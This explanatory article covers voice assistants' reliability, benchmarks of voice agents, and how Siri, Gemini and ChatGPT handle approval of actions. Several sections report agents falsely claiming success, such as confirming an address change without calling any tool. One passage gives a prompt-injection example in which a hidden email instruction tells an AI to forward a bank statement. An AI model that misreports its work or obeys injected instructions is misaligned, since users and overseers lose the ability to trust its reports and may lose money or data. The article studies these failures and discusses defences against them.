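One of the employees in the Business Insider report asked Alexa+ to turn off a light. It turned off the whole power strip, which also ran an aquarium filter, and the fish died. Turning off a light, which people would naturally class as a safe task, is safe only if the assistant turns off nothing else.

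### Timers, lights and trust

Amazon's own account is much more positive. Rausch said in the Automated interview that people who already had many smart home devices used them 50% more at the end of their first month with Alexa+. Customers spent 25% more time listening to music and talked to their devices two to three times as much as before. Amazon told Business Insider that tens of millions of people had access and that the "overwhelming majority" of feedback was positive. It told Pogue that most customers did not share his experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs he reported.

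None of these statements includes a satisfaction score or a failure rate. The growth in conversation is particularly hard to interpret because failures add to it too. Pogue's request for "Take Five" would have taken one exchange if Alexa+ had played the song. The rise in listening is stronger evidence that people like the new version, although wrong songs presumably count towards it. Rausch says smart home use rose because everyone in a household can now speak naturally to the devices, which fits what Wroclawski saw with his son. So Alexa+ may well be easier for many people to use but less reliable for some who already knew the old commands.

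Those experienced users have the most trust to lose, because their trust was based on good evidence. If a request has worked 300 times in a row, a user can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, according to a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). Amazon has replaced the underlying system, so most of that evidence no longer applies. Someone who cancels one alarm a day would need another ten months without a failure to be as confident in Alexa+.

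Until then, it may make sense to check even a timer. Suppose a lost timer ruins a dinner that took 20 minutes to make, and asking "how long is left?" takes five seconds and always reveals the problem. By the rule used for telephone systems, asking is worthwhile if more than one timer in 240 fails. Asking takes little effort, but people use a kitchen timer so that they can stop thinking about the time.

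Failures at simple tasks may also make it harder for users to regain trust after other failures. Interviews by Baughan and colleagues suggest that people rebuild their trust in an assistant through simple tasks such as playing music. If Alexa+ sends an Uber to the wrong address and then fails to play a song, the user can't rebuild trust that way.

People in those interviews could also give up one task and keep the others. Alexa+ makes this harder because the upgrade applies to every compatible Echo in a home. Someone who still has an older, incompatible speaker may be able to keep the old Alexa on it for alarms and use Alexa+ for restaurant bookings, but other customers have to choose between the two versions. Roose and Thalberg both went back to the old one. Roose had liked booking a table by voice, and Alexa+ had done it correctly, but he gave that up along with the unreliable alarms.

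## Tests of voice agents: finished tasks, failed tasks and false reports of success

Reviews of Alexa+ show that an assistant sometimes claims to have done something it hasn't, but one reviewer testing at home can't measure how often this happens. Researchers can measure it with a benchmark, because they control the database that the agent is supposed to change. When the call ends, they check whether the right records changed, whatever the agent told the caller.

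### A customer with a jigsaw puzzle

*τ-Voice* is a benchmark of this kind from Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service. Its 278 tasks involve a shop (114), a telephone company (114) and an airline (50). The agent works for the business, whereas Alexa acts for the person speaking, but both have to turn speech into the right action. A second AI system plays the customer, writing lines that a speech synthesiser reads aloud in one of seven voices. Software can add street noise, a barking dog or gaps in the sound. The customer and the agent can talk at the same time.

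In task 41, a customer calls to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The customer starts to explain that there are two problems, but the agent, Google's Gemini Live, interrupts with "Hello!" About a minute later it asks which problem to deal with first. The customer answers "Jigsaw first", and the agent is silent for five seconds. When the customer says "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent replies, "Sure, take your time." It then finds the order and offers a choice of 500-piece puzzles.

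The researchers score these conversational slips separately. For the agent to complete the task, the final database must show that the right puzzle was exchanged and contain the right address. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the caller certain things.

### Scores for voice and text

Sierra took the tasks, tools and grading from an older text benchmark, so it can compare voice and text agents on the same problems. When the paper appeared in March 2026, the text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Three voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions.

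Those scores are already out of date. In the table, the first two figures come from Sierra's own account of *τ-Voice*, and the others from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

| Date | Voice agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's first gpt-realtime | 30% |
| April 2026 | xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, on Sierra's leaderboard | 67% |
| May 2026 | The same agent, tested by Artificial Analysis | 52.1% |
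| October 2026 | Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra doing the reasoning | 74.5% |
| November 2026 | Phonic 1 | 79.9% |

*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives the May figure, Riley's *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (2026) gives the October ones, and Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜* (the Chinese edition of its speech-to-speech leaderboard) gives the newest. One agent's scores differ by 15 points depending on who ran the test, so a lead of two or three points means little.

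Voice has clearly narrowed the gap with text a great deal, but at 79.9% it is probably still more than five points behind. Sierra's figure of about 85% for text comes from models of late 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. Artificial Analysis also labels its current chart τ-Voice 2.0. According to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, that version has 150 tasks and a different simulated caller, and its scores are not comparable with those of version 1.0. It isn't clear whether all the scores on the chart come from the new version.

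The March paper is still the best source on what noise and accents do. The researchers took the shop tasks and added one difficulty at a time:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With background noise and a poor line | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions, coughs and remarks to other people | 33% | 57% | 52% |
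| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Noise lowered scores the least on average. Accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by only one, so how well a voice agent works can depend heavily on the speaker's accent and on which company built the agent. The accents were synthetic and all three agents now have successors, so we can't tell from the table which speakers would have trouble today.

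Voice agents do much better on simpler errands. Artificial Analysis also asks people to call two unnamed agents with the same request, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas and a side dish for under $45. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-Realtime-2.1 made the right final tool calls in 91.5% of these conversations, though it completes only 45.7% of the τ-Voice tasks. Gemini 3.8 Live did so in 93.2% of the conversations and completes 30.1% of the τ-Voice tasks.

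The grading explains part of this gap. Artificial Analysis leaves out conversations in which the caller strayed from the task, and it does not penalise an agent for misspelling a name the caller never spelled out. But the errands are also closer to what people ask of a household assistant than disputes over fare rules are. On these errands, the best agents now fail about once in 15 to 20 attempts.

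### Succeeding every time

Someone who delegates the same task every day needs to know whether the agent will keep getting it right. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *p* raised to the power *k*. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would therefore get eight in a row right only 43% of the time. It would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts to have a 90% chance of getting eight in a row right. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which requires twenty successes in a row. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would manage that about one time in eight.

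A voice agent's repeated attempts at a task are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) ran five commercial voice agents through 144 scenarios, most of them calls to a bank, an insurer, a travel company, a healthcare provider or a delivery firm. Each agent attempted each scenario at least five times. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 43.3% of single attempts. If its attempts had been independent, it would have passed three in a row about 8% of the time, but it did so 21.2% of the time. It tended to pass the same scenarios repeatedly and to keep failing others.

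Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of a user's tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the rest. Its average success rate is 90%, but it will get eight attempts in a row right on 58% of the tasks, compared with 43% if it succeeded 90% of the time at every task. This unevenness helps users because they can learn which tasks to delegate and which to do themselves, but only if they find out when the agent fails.

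Pass rates also varied by subject. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 20% of attempts at banking scenarios and 67% at travel ones, though the right outcome in the travel scenarios was most often to change nothing. All the callers used a simulated phone line, and the agents misheard about one in six of the credentials callers gave. Such an error usually stops the call before the agent can do any harm, so the failure is inconvenient but obvious.

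### Good conversation and unfinished work

How responsive a voice agent sounds is a poor guide to whether it completes its tasks. In tests by Bhosale and colleagues, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed about 1% of the tasks but scored 0.566 out of 1 for taking turns in conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live completed 40% and scored 0.388, losing points because it paused to call its tools.

Human callers seem to have similar trouble. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its fastest setting has the highest preference rating, and it made the right final tool calls 74.6% of the time. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so 91.5% of the time, but going by the ratings, about 71% of people would prefer the Gemini model. The ratings may include conversations in which the agent only had to answer questions. The participants also weren't expecting a real pizza, so they couldn't learn from its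 arrival which agent had ordered it.

### What happened and what the user heard

A call can go wrong in the action, in the report or in both. Four combinations matter most for silent failure:

| What happened | What the assistant said | A typical cause | What the user does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The connection drops before the agent acts | Waits, then asks again |
| Nothing | "Done" | The agent never calls the tool, or ignores its error message | Relies on it |
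| The wrong thing | "Done" | A misheard detail in an otherwise valid call | Relies on it |
| The right thing | Nothing | A timeout, or the connection drops after the action | Asks again, and may get it twice |

A person who asks for a light to be turned on will notice at once if nothing happens and the assistant is silent. In Google researchers' 2023 survey, this kind of failure still reduced confidence in the assistant about as much as a wrong answer did. Silently failing to set a reminder for next Tuesday is worse because the user may not notice in time, particularly if they have already left the room.

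False reports of success occur because a language model generates its tool calls and its replies by the same process. A request to change an address normally ends with a confirmation, so the model can produce one even when it has skipped the tool call that should come first. One of the agents in *τ-Voice* told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. In other cases the agent makes the call, the tool returns an error, and the agent carries on as if the call had worked.

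When an agent does the wrong thing, its false report of success may still match the record, because the tool accepted the call. Such errors often begin with a single wrong value. An email address with one wrong letter, for example, is useless or belongs to somebody else. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compared speech recognisers on 300 recordings that contained 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two of the recognisers got about 10% of words wrong, but one transcribed 87% of the exact values correctly and the other 79%, a difference that a general accuracy figure would not have revealed.

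The unreported success is the least familiar of the four. Suppose the assistant waits ten seconds for the mail service to reply, then gives up, and the service sends the email a second later. The assistant may say nothing or report a failure, so the user sends the email again. Jon gets two messages, which is harmless, but a duplicate bank transfer would not be. If the assistant attaches the same identifying number to both requests, the service can recognise the second as a repeat and ignore it. This doesn't help if the user asks again in a new conversation and the assistant gives the request a new number.

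Benchmarks mostly miss failures caused by slow or broken connections. The simulated tools in τ-Voice and DuplexWorld respond instantly, and both Bhosale's team and Artificial Analysis rerun any call that an infrastructure fault spoils. It is fair not to count a dropped line against a model, but these methods exclude two common causes of silent failure, so silent failures may be more common in ordinary use than in these tests.

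### How often agents falsely report success

Most measurements of false success reports come from tests of text agents. Older tests of voice agents often weren't designed to detect such reports. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), for example, paired over 6,000 synthetic spoken requests with the tool calls they should produce, so it tests the calls but not what the agent tells the user afterwards.

| Source | Agents | What it counted | Result |
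|---|---|---|---|
| *Empty Commitments* | Text | Replies claiming an action that never happened | 8.7% |
| *Empty Commitments*, memory test | Text | Replies claiming to have saved a preference without saving it | 10.4% |
| Advani | Text | Failed tasks that the agent reported as complete | 75.8% |
| *τ-Voice* | Voice | Failed calls in which the first serious error was a hallucination | 12 of 91 |

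The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be ranked. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open-weight models that had no tools. The models claimed a finished action in 8.7% of replies, promised something they had no means of doing in 37.2%, and openly declined in 41.2%.

Advani studied agents that carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, which is closer to what Alexa+ does. The 75.8% is the share of failed tasks that agents reported as successes, and it covers only agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. If such an agent failed at 20% of its tasks and reported all its real successes, about 15% of all its tasks would end in a false report, and roughly one in six of its reports of success would be false. At a failure rate of 5%, one in 26 would be false.

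The agents falsely reported success more often on easier tasks, because they claimed to have finished after doing very little. This is a problem for users, who would naturally focus their checking on difficult requests.

The evidence for voice agents is thinner. Two people classified 91 failed calls from *τ-Voice*, and in 12 of them the first serious error was that the agent had made something up. Not all 12 were false claims of success, and a call in which the agent first misheard a name and later falsely claimed to have finished would be counted in another category. The researchers also chose tasks that text models could do, so the share may differ on other tasks. *VAmoS Bench*, which uses calls about bank cards, is better suited to finding false reports because its grader can compare everything the agent said with every tool call and the rows it returned. Voice agents do make false reports,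 as with the shipping address, but nobody has yet established how often a person at home would get one.

Companies' own figures can't replace these tests. Call centres often report "containment", the share of calls that the automated system handles without passing them to a person. According to Riley, Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day for the satellite internet provider Starlink, and SpaceXSI (as xAI is now called) puts the share it resolves alone at roughly 70%. If a caller hangs up believing a false report of success, the call never reaches a person, so the company may count it as a success unless it checks its records afterwards.

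### What silence costs

A made-up example shows how much depends on whether the user hears about a failure. Typing a message takes 30 seconds, dictating one takes 8, and checking the sent folder takes 15. One dictated message in 20 fails. When the user finds out, they type it instead, but a failure that nobody notices wastes half an hour (1,800 seconds).

| What the user does | Calculation | Average cost in seconds |
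|---|---|---|
| Types every message | 30 | 30 |
| Dictates, and the assistant announces failures | 8 + 0.05 × 30 | 9.5 |
| Dictates, failures are silent, always checks | 8 + 15 + 0.05 × 30 | 24.5 |
| Dictates, failures are silent, never checks | 8 + 0.05 × 1,800 | 98 |

The assistant is equally unreliable in the last three rows. If it announces its failures, dictating takes a third as long as typing. If it doesn't, a careful user saves only 5.5 seconds per message and has to pick up the phone anyway, which removes most of the reason for speaking. A trusting user would be much better off typing.

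An assistant that always reports its failures can be better than a more reliable one that fails silently. If the first fails 10% of the time, a message takes 11 seconds on average. If the second fails 1% of the time, a message takes 26 seconds when users don't check and 23.3 seconds when they do. Checking every message sent by the silent assistant is no longer worthwhile once its failure rate drops below about 0.85%, or one message in 118.

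If 5% of tasks fail, checking is worthwhile only when an unnoticed failure would waste more than 330 seconds of the user's time, so it makes sense to check an email to a landlord but not one to a friend about lunch.

The trusting user's average loss is a minute and a half per message, but they lose nothing on 19 messages out of 20 and half an hour on the other. For about 60% of users, the first ten messages would all succeed. If failures are silent, the other 40% would think theirs had too, so all users would have some reason to stop checking.

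### Records, receipts, sounds and undo

The most direct remedy is to base the report on the system's record instead of leaving it to the model. The software can let the assistant say "sent" only after the mail service has confirmed the message, and otherwise make it say that the message has not been sent. This should also make the model less likely to fabricate results. In tests on text agents, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that most fabrication occurred when the agent received no signal that its tool had failed.

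Instructions also help. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six text models on 100 tasks, each with a failed tool result, and collected 3,600 responses. When given a structured policy for reporting failures, the models falsely claimed success far less often and still gave useful answers. Their usefulness matters because an assistant could avoid every false claim by refusing to commit to anything.

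A company might instead have a second model read the conversation and look for false claims. Advani found that models used as judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done, so the same message can mislead both the user and the judge. A detector that used the sequence of tool calls did much better. It usually ranked a false success as more suspicious than another run, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

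Records also miss some failures. A mail service may confirm that it has accepted a message and then fail to deliver it. If the agent wrote to the wrong Jon, the record will correctly show that the message was sent. Partial improvements are still valuable. In the example above, an assistant that announced nine failures in ten would reduce the time lost by a user who never checks from 98 seconds to about 18, and half of the remaining loss would come from the one failure in ten that it missed.

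A receipt gives the user evidence from a source other than the model. When a restaurant texts a booking reference, the diner knows that the restaurant has the booking. The text needs to come from the restaurant by a separate route, because an assistant that can invent a booking can also invent a reference number. If the receipt includes the date and the number of guests, a diner who reads it can also catch a wrong booking. However, a missing receipt doesn't alert anyone. Someone who books one table a month may notice that it didn't come, but someone who gets thirty notifications a day will probably stop reading them.

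Progress sounds, such as a quiet ticking while the agent works, help with silences. Users can tell that the agent has heard the request, so they are less likely to repeat it and book a second taxi by mistake. Such a sound would have suited Gemini's pauses in the DuplexWorld calls. But designers have to connect the sound to the actual tool call, because a sound that plays whenever the model is busy shows only that it is busy. A cheerful chime at the end of a false report makes matters worse. Separate sounds for success and failure work only for people who have learned which is which.

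Undo is most useful when the agent has done the wrong thing. If the assistant says "emailing Jon Smith" and holds the message for 30 seconds, the user has time to object and doesn't need to do anything if the details are right. The delay hardly matters for a message to a colleague. But undo can't recover a message that the agent never sent. Cancelling can also fail silently. If the assistant says "cancelled" and the email goes out anyway, the user wrongly believes both that the cancellation worked and that the email wasn't sent.

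## Siri, Gemini and ChatGPT: which actions need approval, and where it is given

Because undo helps only after an action, assistant makers also have to decide which actions the user must approve first, and whether a spoken "yes" is enough. Apple, Google and OpenAI have chosen differently. Siri can send a text without asking for approval, and Gemini can send one from a locked phone. ChatGPT shows approval requests on the screen and, on phones and the web, does not accept a spoken "yes".

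### The rules in 2026

Siri normally reads a dictated text message back and asks whether to send it, which MacRumors describes as a nuisance in a long conversation. In 2022, Apple added an iOS 16 setting, "Automatically Send Messages", that turns off this confirmation. iPhone Life's *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation* (2026) shows the setting in iOS 27, with extra switches for headphones, CarPlay, and Home. Users can therefore skip confirmation when they are holding the phone and can see the message, but keep it when they are driving and can't.

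Siri may still read messages aloud when the setting is on. A 2024 post on Apple's support forum, *Missing 'Automatically Send Messages' setting in Siri for iOS 18*, appears to quote Apple's guide, according to which Siri sends the message right after reading it aloud. That would replace explicit confirmation with implicit confirmation and leave very little time to object. The poster was annoyed that the setting seemed to have disappeared and wanted it back.

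Gemini users on Android can send a message by saying "text", a contact's name and the message. Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* doesn't mention a confirmation before sending. Users can also ask Gemini to draft a message, have it rewritten, and then approve it by saying "Send it to" and a name. By default, Gemini uses whichever app it last used to message that person, which may not be the one the user intended. Messaging doesn't yet work in Gemini Live, the mode for continuous conversation.

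A separate setting lets Gemini make calls and send texts while the phone is locked, according to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* says Gemini can use the phone's call log to help it call the right person. Gemini can also operate other apps on its own for longer jobs, such as booking a ride to the airport. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* tells users to review and confirm Gemini's plan "if needed". Gemini then works in the background, even if the user closes the chat.

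ChatGPT users can choose how often connected apps, such as an email account, ask for permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The last is available only for some apps and accounts. An action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email and making a purchase or other financial transaction. ChatGPT may refuse some requests without offering the user a choice.

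When an action needs approval during a voice conversation on a phone or the web, ChatGPT asks the user to look at the screen and tap a button. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* states that "spoken approval is not supported".

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for purchases on 13 November 2026. It is available first to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers through dots, agents that can schedule meetings and arrange travel, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

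| Assistant and action | What the user has to do | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| Siri: send a text | Confirm it, unless automatic sending is on | iOS 27, 2026 |
| Gemini: send a text | Ask for it; Google describes no further step | Undated help page |
| Gemini: book a ride in another app | Review and confirm a plan, "if needed" | Undated help page |
| Gemini: buy from a Shopify merchant | Use Shopify's own checkout | March 2026 |
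| ChatGPT: send an email or message | Often tap a card on the screen, depending on the settings | October 2026 (voice rule) |
| ChatGPT: buy something with Wallet | Review the purchase, then use Face ID, a fingerprint or similar | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT: trade assets through a plugin | Confirm each trade separately with the provider | November 2026 |

The sources describe no bank transfers by Siri or Gemini. The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is an asset trade, which OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* covers. Users must approve each trade separately, whatever the app's permission setting. Because a message from ChatGPT doesn't establish that a trade went through, OpenAI also tells users to check the provider's receipt, which is good advice for any task that can fail silently.

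Shopping inside chatbots is changing quickly, partly for reasons that have little to do with users' trust in voice assistants. In March 2026, OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout, its earlier system for buying inside ChatGPT, and let merchants use their own checkouts. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) mentions trouble with signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate, and handling baskets with several items. Shopify opened its checkout to ChatGPT and Gemini the same month, and Gap announced that customers would be able to buy its clothes inside Gemini, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retreats From In‑Chat Checkout*.

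### Speaking the request and approving on a screen

Under these rules, a ChatGPT user commonly speaks the request, the agent prepares the email or fills the basket, and the user approves the result on a screen. The user can make the request quickly by voice and still check the details by eye.

The pattern is becoming more important because OpenAI wants people to use voice for longer jobs. In July 2026 it released GPT-Live, a group of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a search or more thought, GPT-Live passes it to another model and keeps talking while that model works. At launch the other model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI promised to replace as newer ones appeared (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). By the end of October, ChatGPT was using an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1. Atty Eleti, who leads the product, told reporters that voice could become "the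 primary interface to computing" and manage long-running work by agents (Axios, *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*).

Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI brought the models to its desktop app, where users can start several tasks in one conversation. In the company's example, someone planning a work trip asks ChatGPT to check their calendar for conflicts, search their inbox for flight changes, and prepare meeting notes, all "while you make coffee". Forlini (2026) calls this hands-free in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*.

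None of the three tasks sends anything or spends money, so the user can stay with the coffee. If the flight had changed and the agent needed to email the hotel, it might have to wait for the user to approve the email. A task that is still running when the user ends a voice call can continue as text, and tasks that start automatically, for example when an email arrives, pause until the user has reviewed any action that needs approval. Someone who asks for an email to the hotel and then goes out may assume it was sent while the approval card is still unread on their phone, even though the assistant has said nothing false. An assistant can reduce this risk by saying "I've written it, but I can't send it until you approve it", and by sending a reminder if the user doesn't respond.

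### Wrong details, the wrong person and hidden instructions

An approval screen has several functions, and users have asked for only some of them. In Luger and Sellen's interviews, people wanted to see that the assistant had carried out a complex task accurately. Showing the items and the total before a purchase helps meet that need. People who turn on Siri's automatic sending prefer to skip this check, at least for texts.

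The fingerprint check helps establish who is approving the action. An assistant that accepts a spoken "yes" has to work out who spoke, because the word could come from a guest, a child or a television, and a cloned voice may be good enough to fool software that recognises the owner. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT's voice mode may respond when people are talking to one another. People say "mhmm" and "yeah" to show that they are listening, as GPT-Live does, so a user who murmurs "yeah" while the agent describes a purchase may not mean to approve it. These are good reasons for OpenAI to refuse spoken approval, though it doesn't cite them.

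Unlocking a phone also helps to show who is giving the command. Letting Gemini send texts from a locked phone is convenient, but another person who picks up the phone may be able to send a message in the owner's name. Many people would accept that risk for texts but not for payments.

Hidden instructions are harder for users to guard against. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their unread email, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. The agent may follow the instruction without the user ever seeing it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can happen with web pages as well as emails, even if the assistant heard every word of the user's request correctly.

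ChatGPT's "allow read actions" level offers some protection here. The agent can read the poisoned email without approval but needs approval to forward the statement, and an approval card for an email the user didn't request should look suspicious. The card is useful only if it shows the real recipient and attachment. If the misled model writes the description, it might call the email "a reply to your bank", so ordinary software should fill in the card from the pending action. A spoken summary has the same weakness, because the model writes it.

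| Check | Wrong recipient or amount | Wrong person giving approval | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken summary and "yes" | Catches it if the user hears the difference | Little protection | Helps only if the summary is accurate |
| Card to tap | Catches it if the user reads the card | Protects as well as the phone's lock does | Helps if the card shows the real action and the user reads it |
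| Card and fingerprint | Same as the card alone | Strong protection | Same as the card alone |
| Substitute card number | No help | No help | Keeps the real number from the agent |

The substitute number in the last row is part of ChatGPT Wallet. The payment network supplies it so that neither the shop nor the agent learns the user's real card number. An agent that has been tricked therefore can't reveal the real number, although it could still propose a bad purchase.

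Payment companies and shops have their own reasons to want these checks. A Mastercard executive quoted by Newsroom America said that purchases by agents "should strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments". Each approval creates a record that the user authorised the purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that shops' payment and risk systems need to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. Wallet's design is therefore weak evidence about what users require, since OpenAI would probably have needed something similar even if every customer had been happy to say "yes".

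### An experiment on spoken permission requests

If people dislike approving things by voice, they should agree less often to a spoken request than to the same request in writing. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in two online experiments in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*. The requests were for permission to use personal data, not to send or buy anything, but the experiments still compared the two ways of asking directly.

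In the first experiment, 343 people in the UK imagined using a voice app for ride booking, fitness or recipes. Half read the app's permission request and half heard it in a synthetic female voice. They could reread or replay it as often as they liked. Then they rated how likely they were to accept on a slider from 0 to 100.

Each person got only one of three versions of the requests. The ride app's mildest version requested a pick-up address and a first name, shared them with nobody and deleted them afterwards. The middle version requested a phone number instead of the name, used it for special offers, shared the data with other European companies and kept it for six months. The most intrusive version requested credit card details for "any other use deemed helpful", shared the data worldwide and kept it for ten years.

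Acceptance fell with each more intrusive version of the request, whether people read it or heard it. Those who heard it were less willing to accept, but the difference was statistically significant only for the middle version (*p* = 0.042, corrected for three comparisons). If the groups were about equal in size, the paper's test statistics suggest that a randomly chosen reader would be more willing than a randomly chosen listener about 64% of the time for the middle version, 61% for the mildest and 55% for the most intrusive. With no difference, the figure would be 50%.

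It isn't clear why listeners were warier. The paper's abstract points to cognitive problems with spoken requests, but the experiment found no reliable difference between the groups in how clear or understandable they rated the requests. About the same share of each group thought the request gave enough information. In their comments, some listeners asked for a written version or a link, and one wrote that the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all". Listeners may have distrusted the voice, or just disliked having nothing to look back at.

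The second experiment tested whether a company could influence the answer by changing how the voice speaks. It used only the fitness app, and all 594 people in the final sample heard the request. The request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and people answered by pressing a button. Some heard both words at normal speed, while others heard either "Accept" or "Decline" sped up by 20%, a change that listeners in an earlier test had found natural. The researchers expected people to favour the slower word because it would stand out more.

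| Request | Normal speed | "Decline" faster | "Accept" faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 87.3% accepted | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Middle | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| Most intrusive | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

Speeding up "Accept" was predicted to make people decline more often, but acceptance rose for two of the three requests. No difference within a single row was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the two altered versions, acceptance was higher than with normal speech (*p* = 0.047). In their final model, the odds of accepting were about 1.6 times as high with either change.

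This result is fragile because the researchers decided to combine the groups after seeing that both seemed to raise acceptance, and they advise caution. They suggest that an uneven sentence might make people fall back on their usual response, which for many is to accept. If the effect is real, it is worrying because people didn't seem to notice it. Those who heard an altered version were no less satisfied with their choice and gave the speed of the words no more weight in explaining it.

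Neither experiment reproduces a real approval by voice. Nobody installed an app or gave up any data, and everyone answered on a screen without time pressure. By contrast, users have eight seconds to answer Alexa's own spoken permission requests before Alexa refers them to the phone app. Leschanowsky and colleagues also tested only female voices. The first experiment suggests that people are somewhat more reluctant to approve a request when they hear it, but that the action requested matters much more than how the request is made.

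### Approving without reading

These approval steps work only if people read what they approve. Most people have tapped "Accept" on hundreds of cookie banners and terms of service, and an assistant's approval card looks much the same. If they tap it out of habit, nobody has checked the action, and the record of the approval isn't evidence that anyone read the card.

The acceptance rates in the table show that people don't always do this. At normal speed, acceptance dropped from 87% to 25% when the request became more intrusive, so most people must have paid attention to the content. But each person answered only one request, so no habit could form. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 18 seconds on the page, because they couldn't have heard the whole recording. This was sensible for their purposes, but it would also exclude people who approve without listening.

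In the first experiment, some people missed details even though they could reread or replay the request. The mildest version stated that the app would delete the data after use, but two people, one who had read it and one who had heard it, still asked how long the app would keep their data. In the second experiment, people who liked trying out new technology were more likely to accept the request, and the odds rose by about half with each extra point on a six-point scale. The researchers think experienced users may accept more automatically, though these people may just be less worried about apps.

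A high approval rate wouldn't prove that people approve by habit, because most requests may be correct. Suppose one approval card in 20 contains an error. A user who catches every error would approve 95% of the cards, and a user who never reads them would approve 100%. If the error rate falls to one in 100, the careful user would approve 99%, and the two would be almost impossible to tell apart. To measure habit, a company would have to insert mistakes, such as a wrong recipient, and count how many users stop them. It could do this safely by blocking those actions whatever the user taps.

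The habit of approving without reading matters more for emails than for bank transfers. Under the rule for when a telephone system should ask, and with the same illustrative costs, a 20-second screen check on an email is worthwhile only if it catches at least two-thirds of errors, while a check on a bank transfer needs to catch only 6%. So even an inattentive user may benefit from being asked about large payments, but constant questions about emails can stop being useful long before people stop reading them.

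### Fewer questions and smaller losses

Requesting approval less often gives users more reason to read each request. If an agent requests approval 40 times a day and only four of the actions could do real harm, it can drop the other 36 requests. ChatGPT's "allow low-risk actions" level works this way. But some approval cards also have an "Always allow" button, which a user tired of being asked can tap without thinking, turning off future checks. OpenAI doesn't offer that button for actions that need additional safety review.

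Companies can also require more effort to approve actions with higher stakes. Requiring a fingerprint for a purchase and nothing for a calendar search is a start, but the categories are still crude. An email to a friend about lunch falls into the same category as one containing medical records, and Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, whether it costs $4 or $400. Someone who buys small things every day may soon stop reading the total.

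For spoken approvals, Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest playing a warning sound first, or having users say a full phrase such as "I accept the presented terms". Such a phrase is unlikely to come up in background conversation, but people can learn to recite it without thinking. Asking for a detail that changes, such as "Say the amount to confirm", might work better. If the assistant was about to pay $500, someone who expected to pay $50 would at least have to say "five hundred dollars" aloud. Researchers would need to test whether people notice the difference, and the paper warns that too much friction can make users give up.

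Spending limits work even when the user isn't paying attention. If the user sets a limit of $20 a day and ordinary software enforces it, the agent can't exceed it, even if it has misheard the request or obeyed a hidden instruction. Small purchases within the limit could still add up to $600 for someone who checks their card statement once a month, so the limit works best with a notification for each payment. A spending limit also doesn't reduce the harm an email can do, because that harm isn't measured in money.

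Delaying an email or payment so that the user can stop it also protects against hidden instructions, provided the user gets a notification about it on a separate device or in an app that the agent doesn't control. The right delay depends on the task. Few people would mind if their first payment to a new recipient took an hour, but an hour's delay would make an assistant useless for ordering a taxi.

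## Assistants with no screen to check: blind users, the Humane AI Pin and OpenAI's planned speaker

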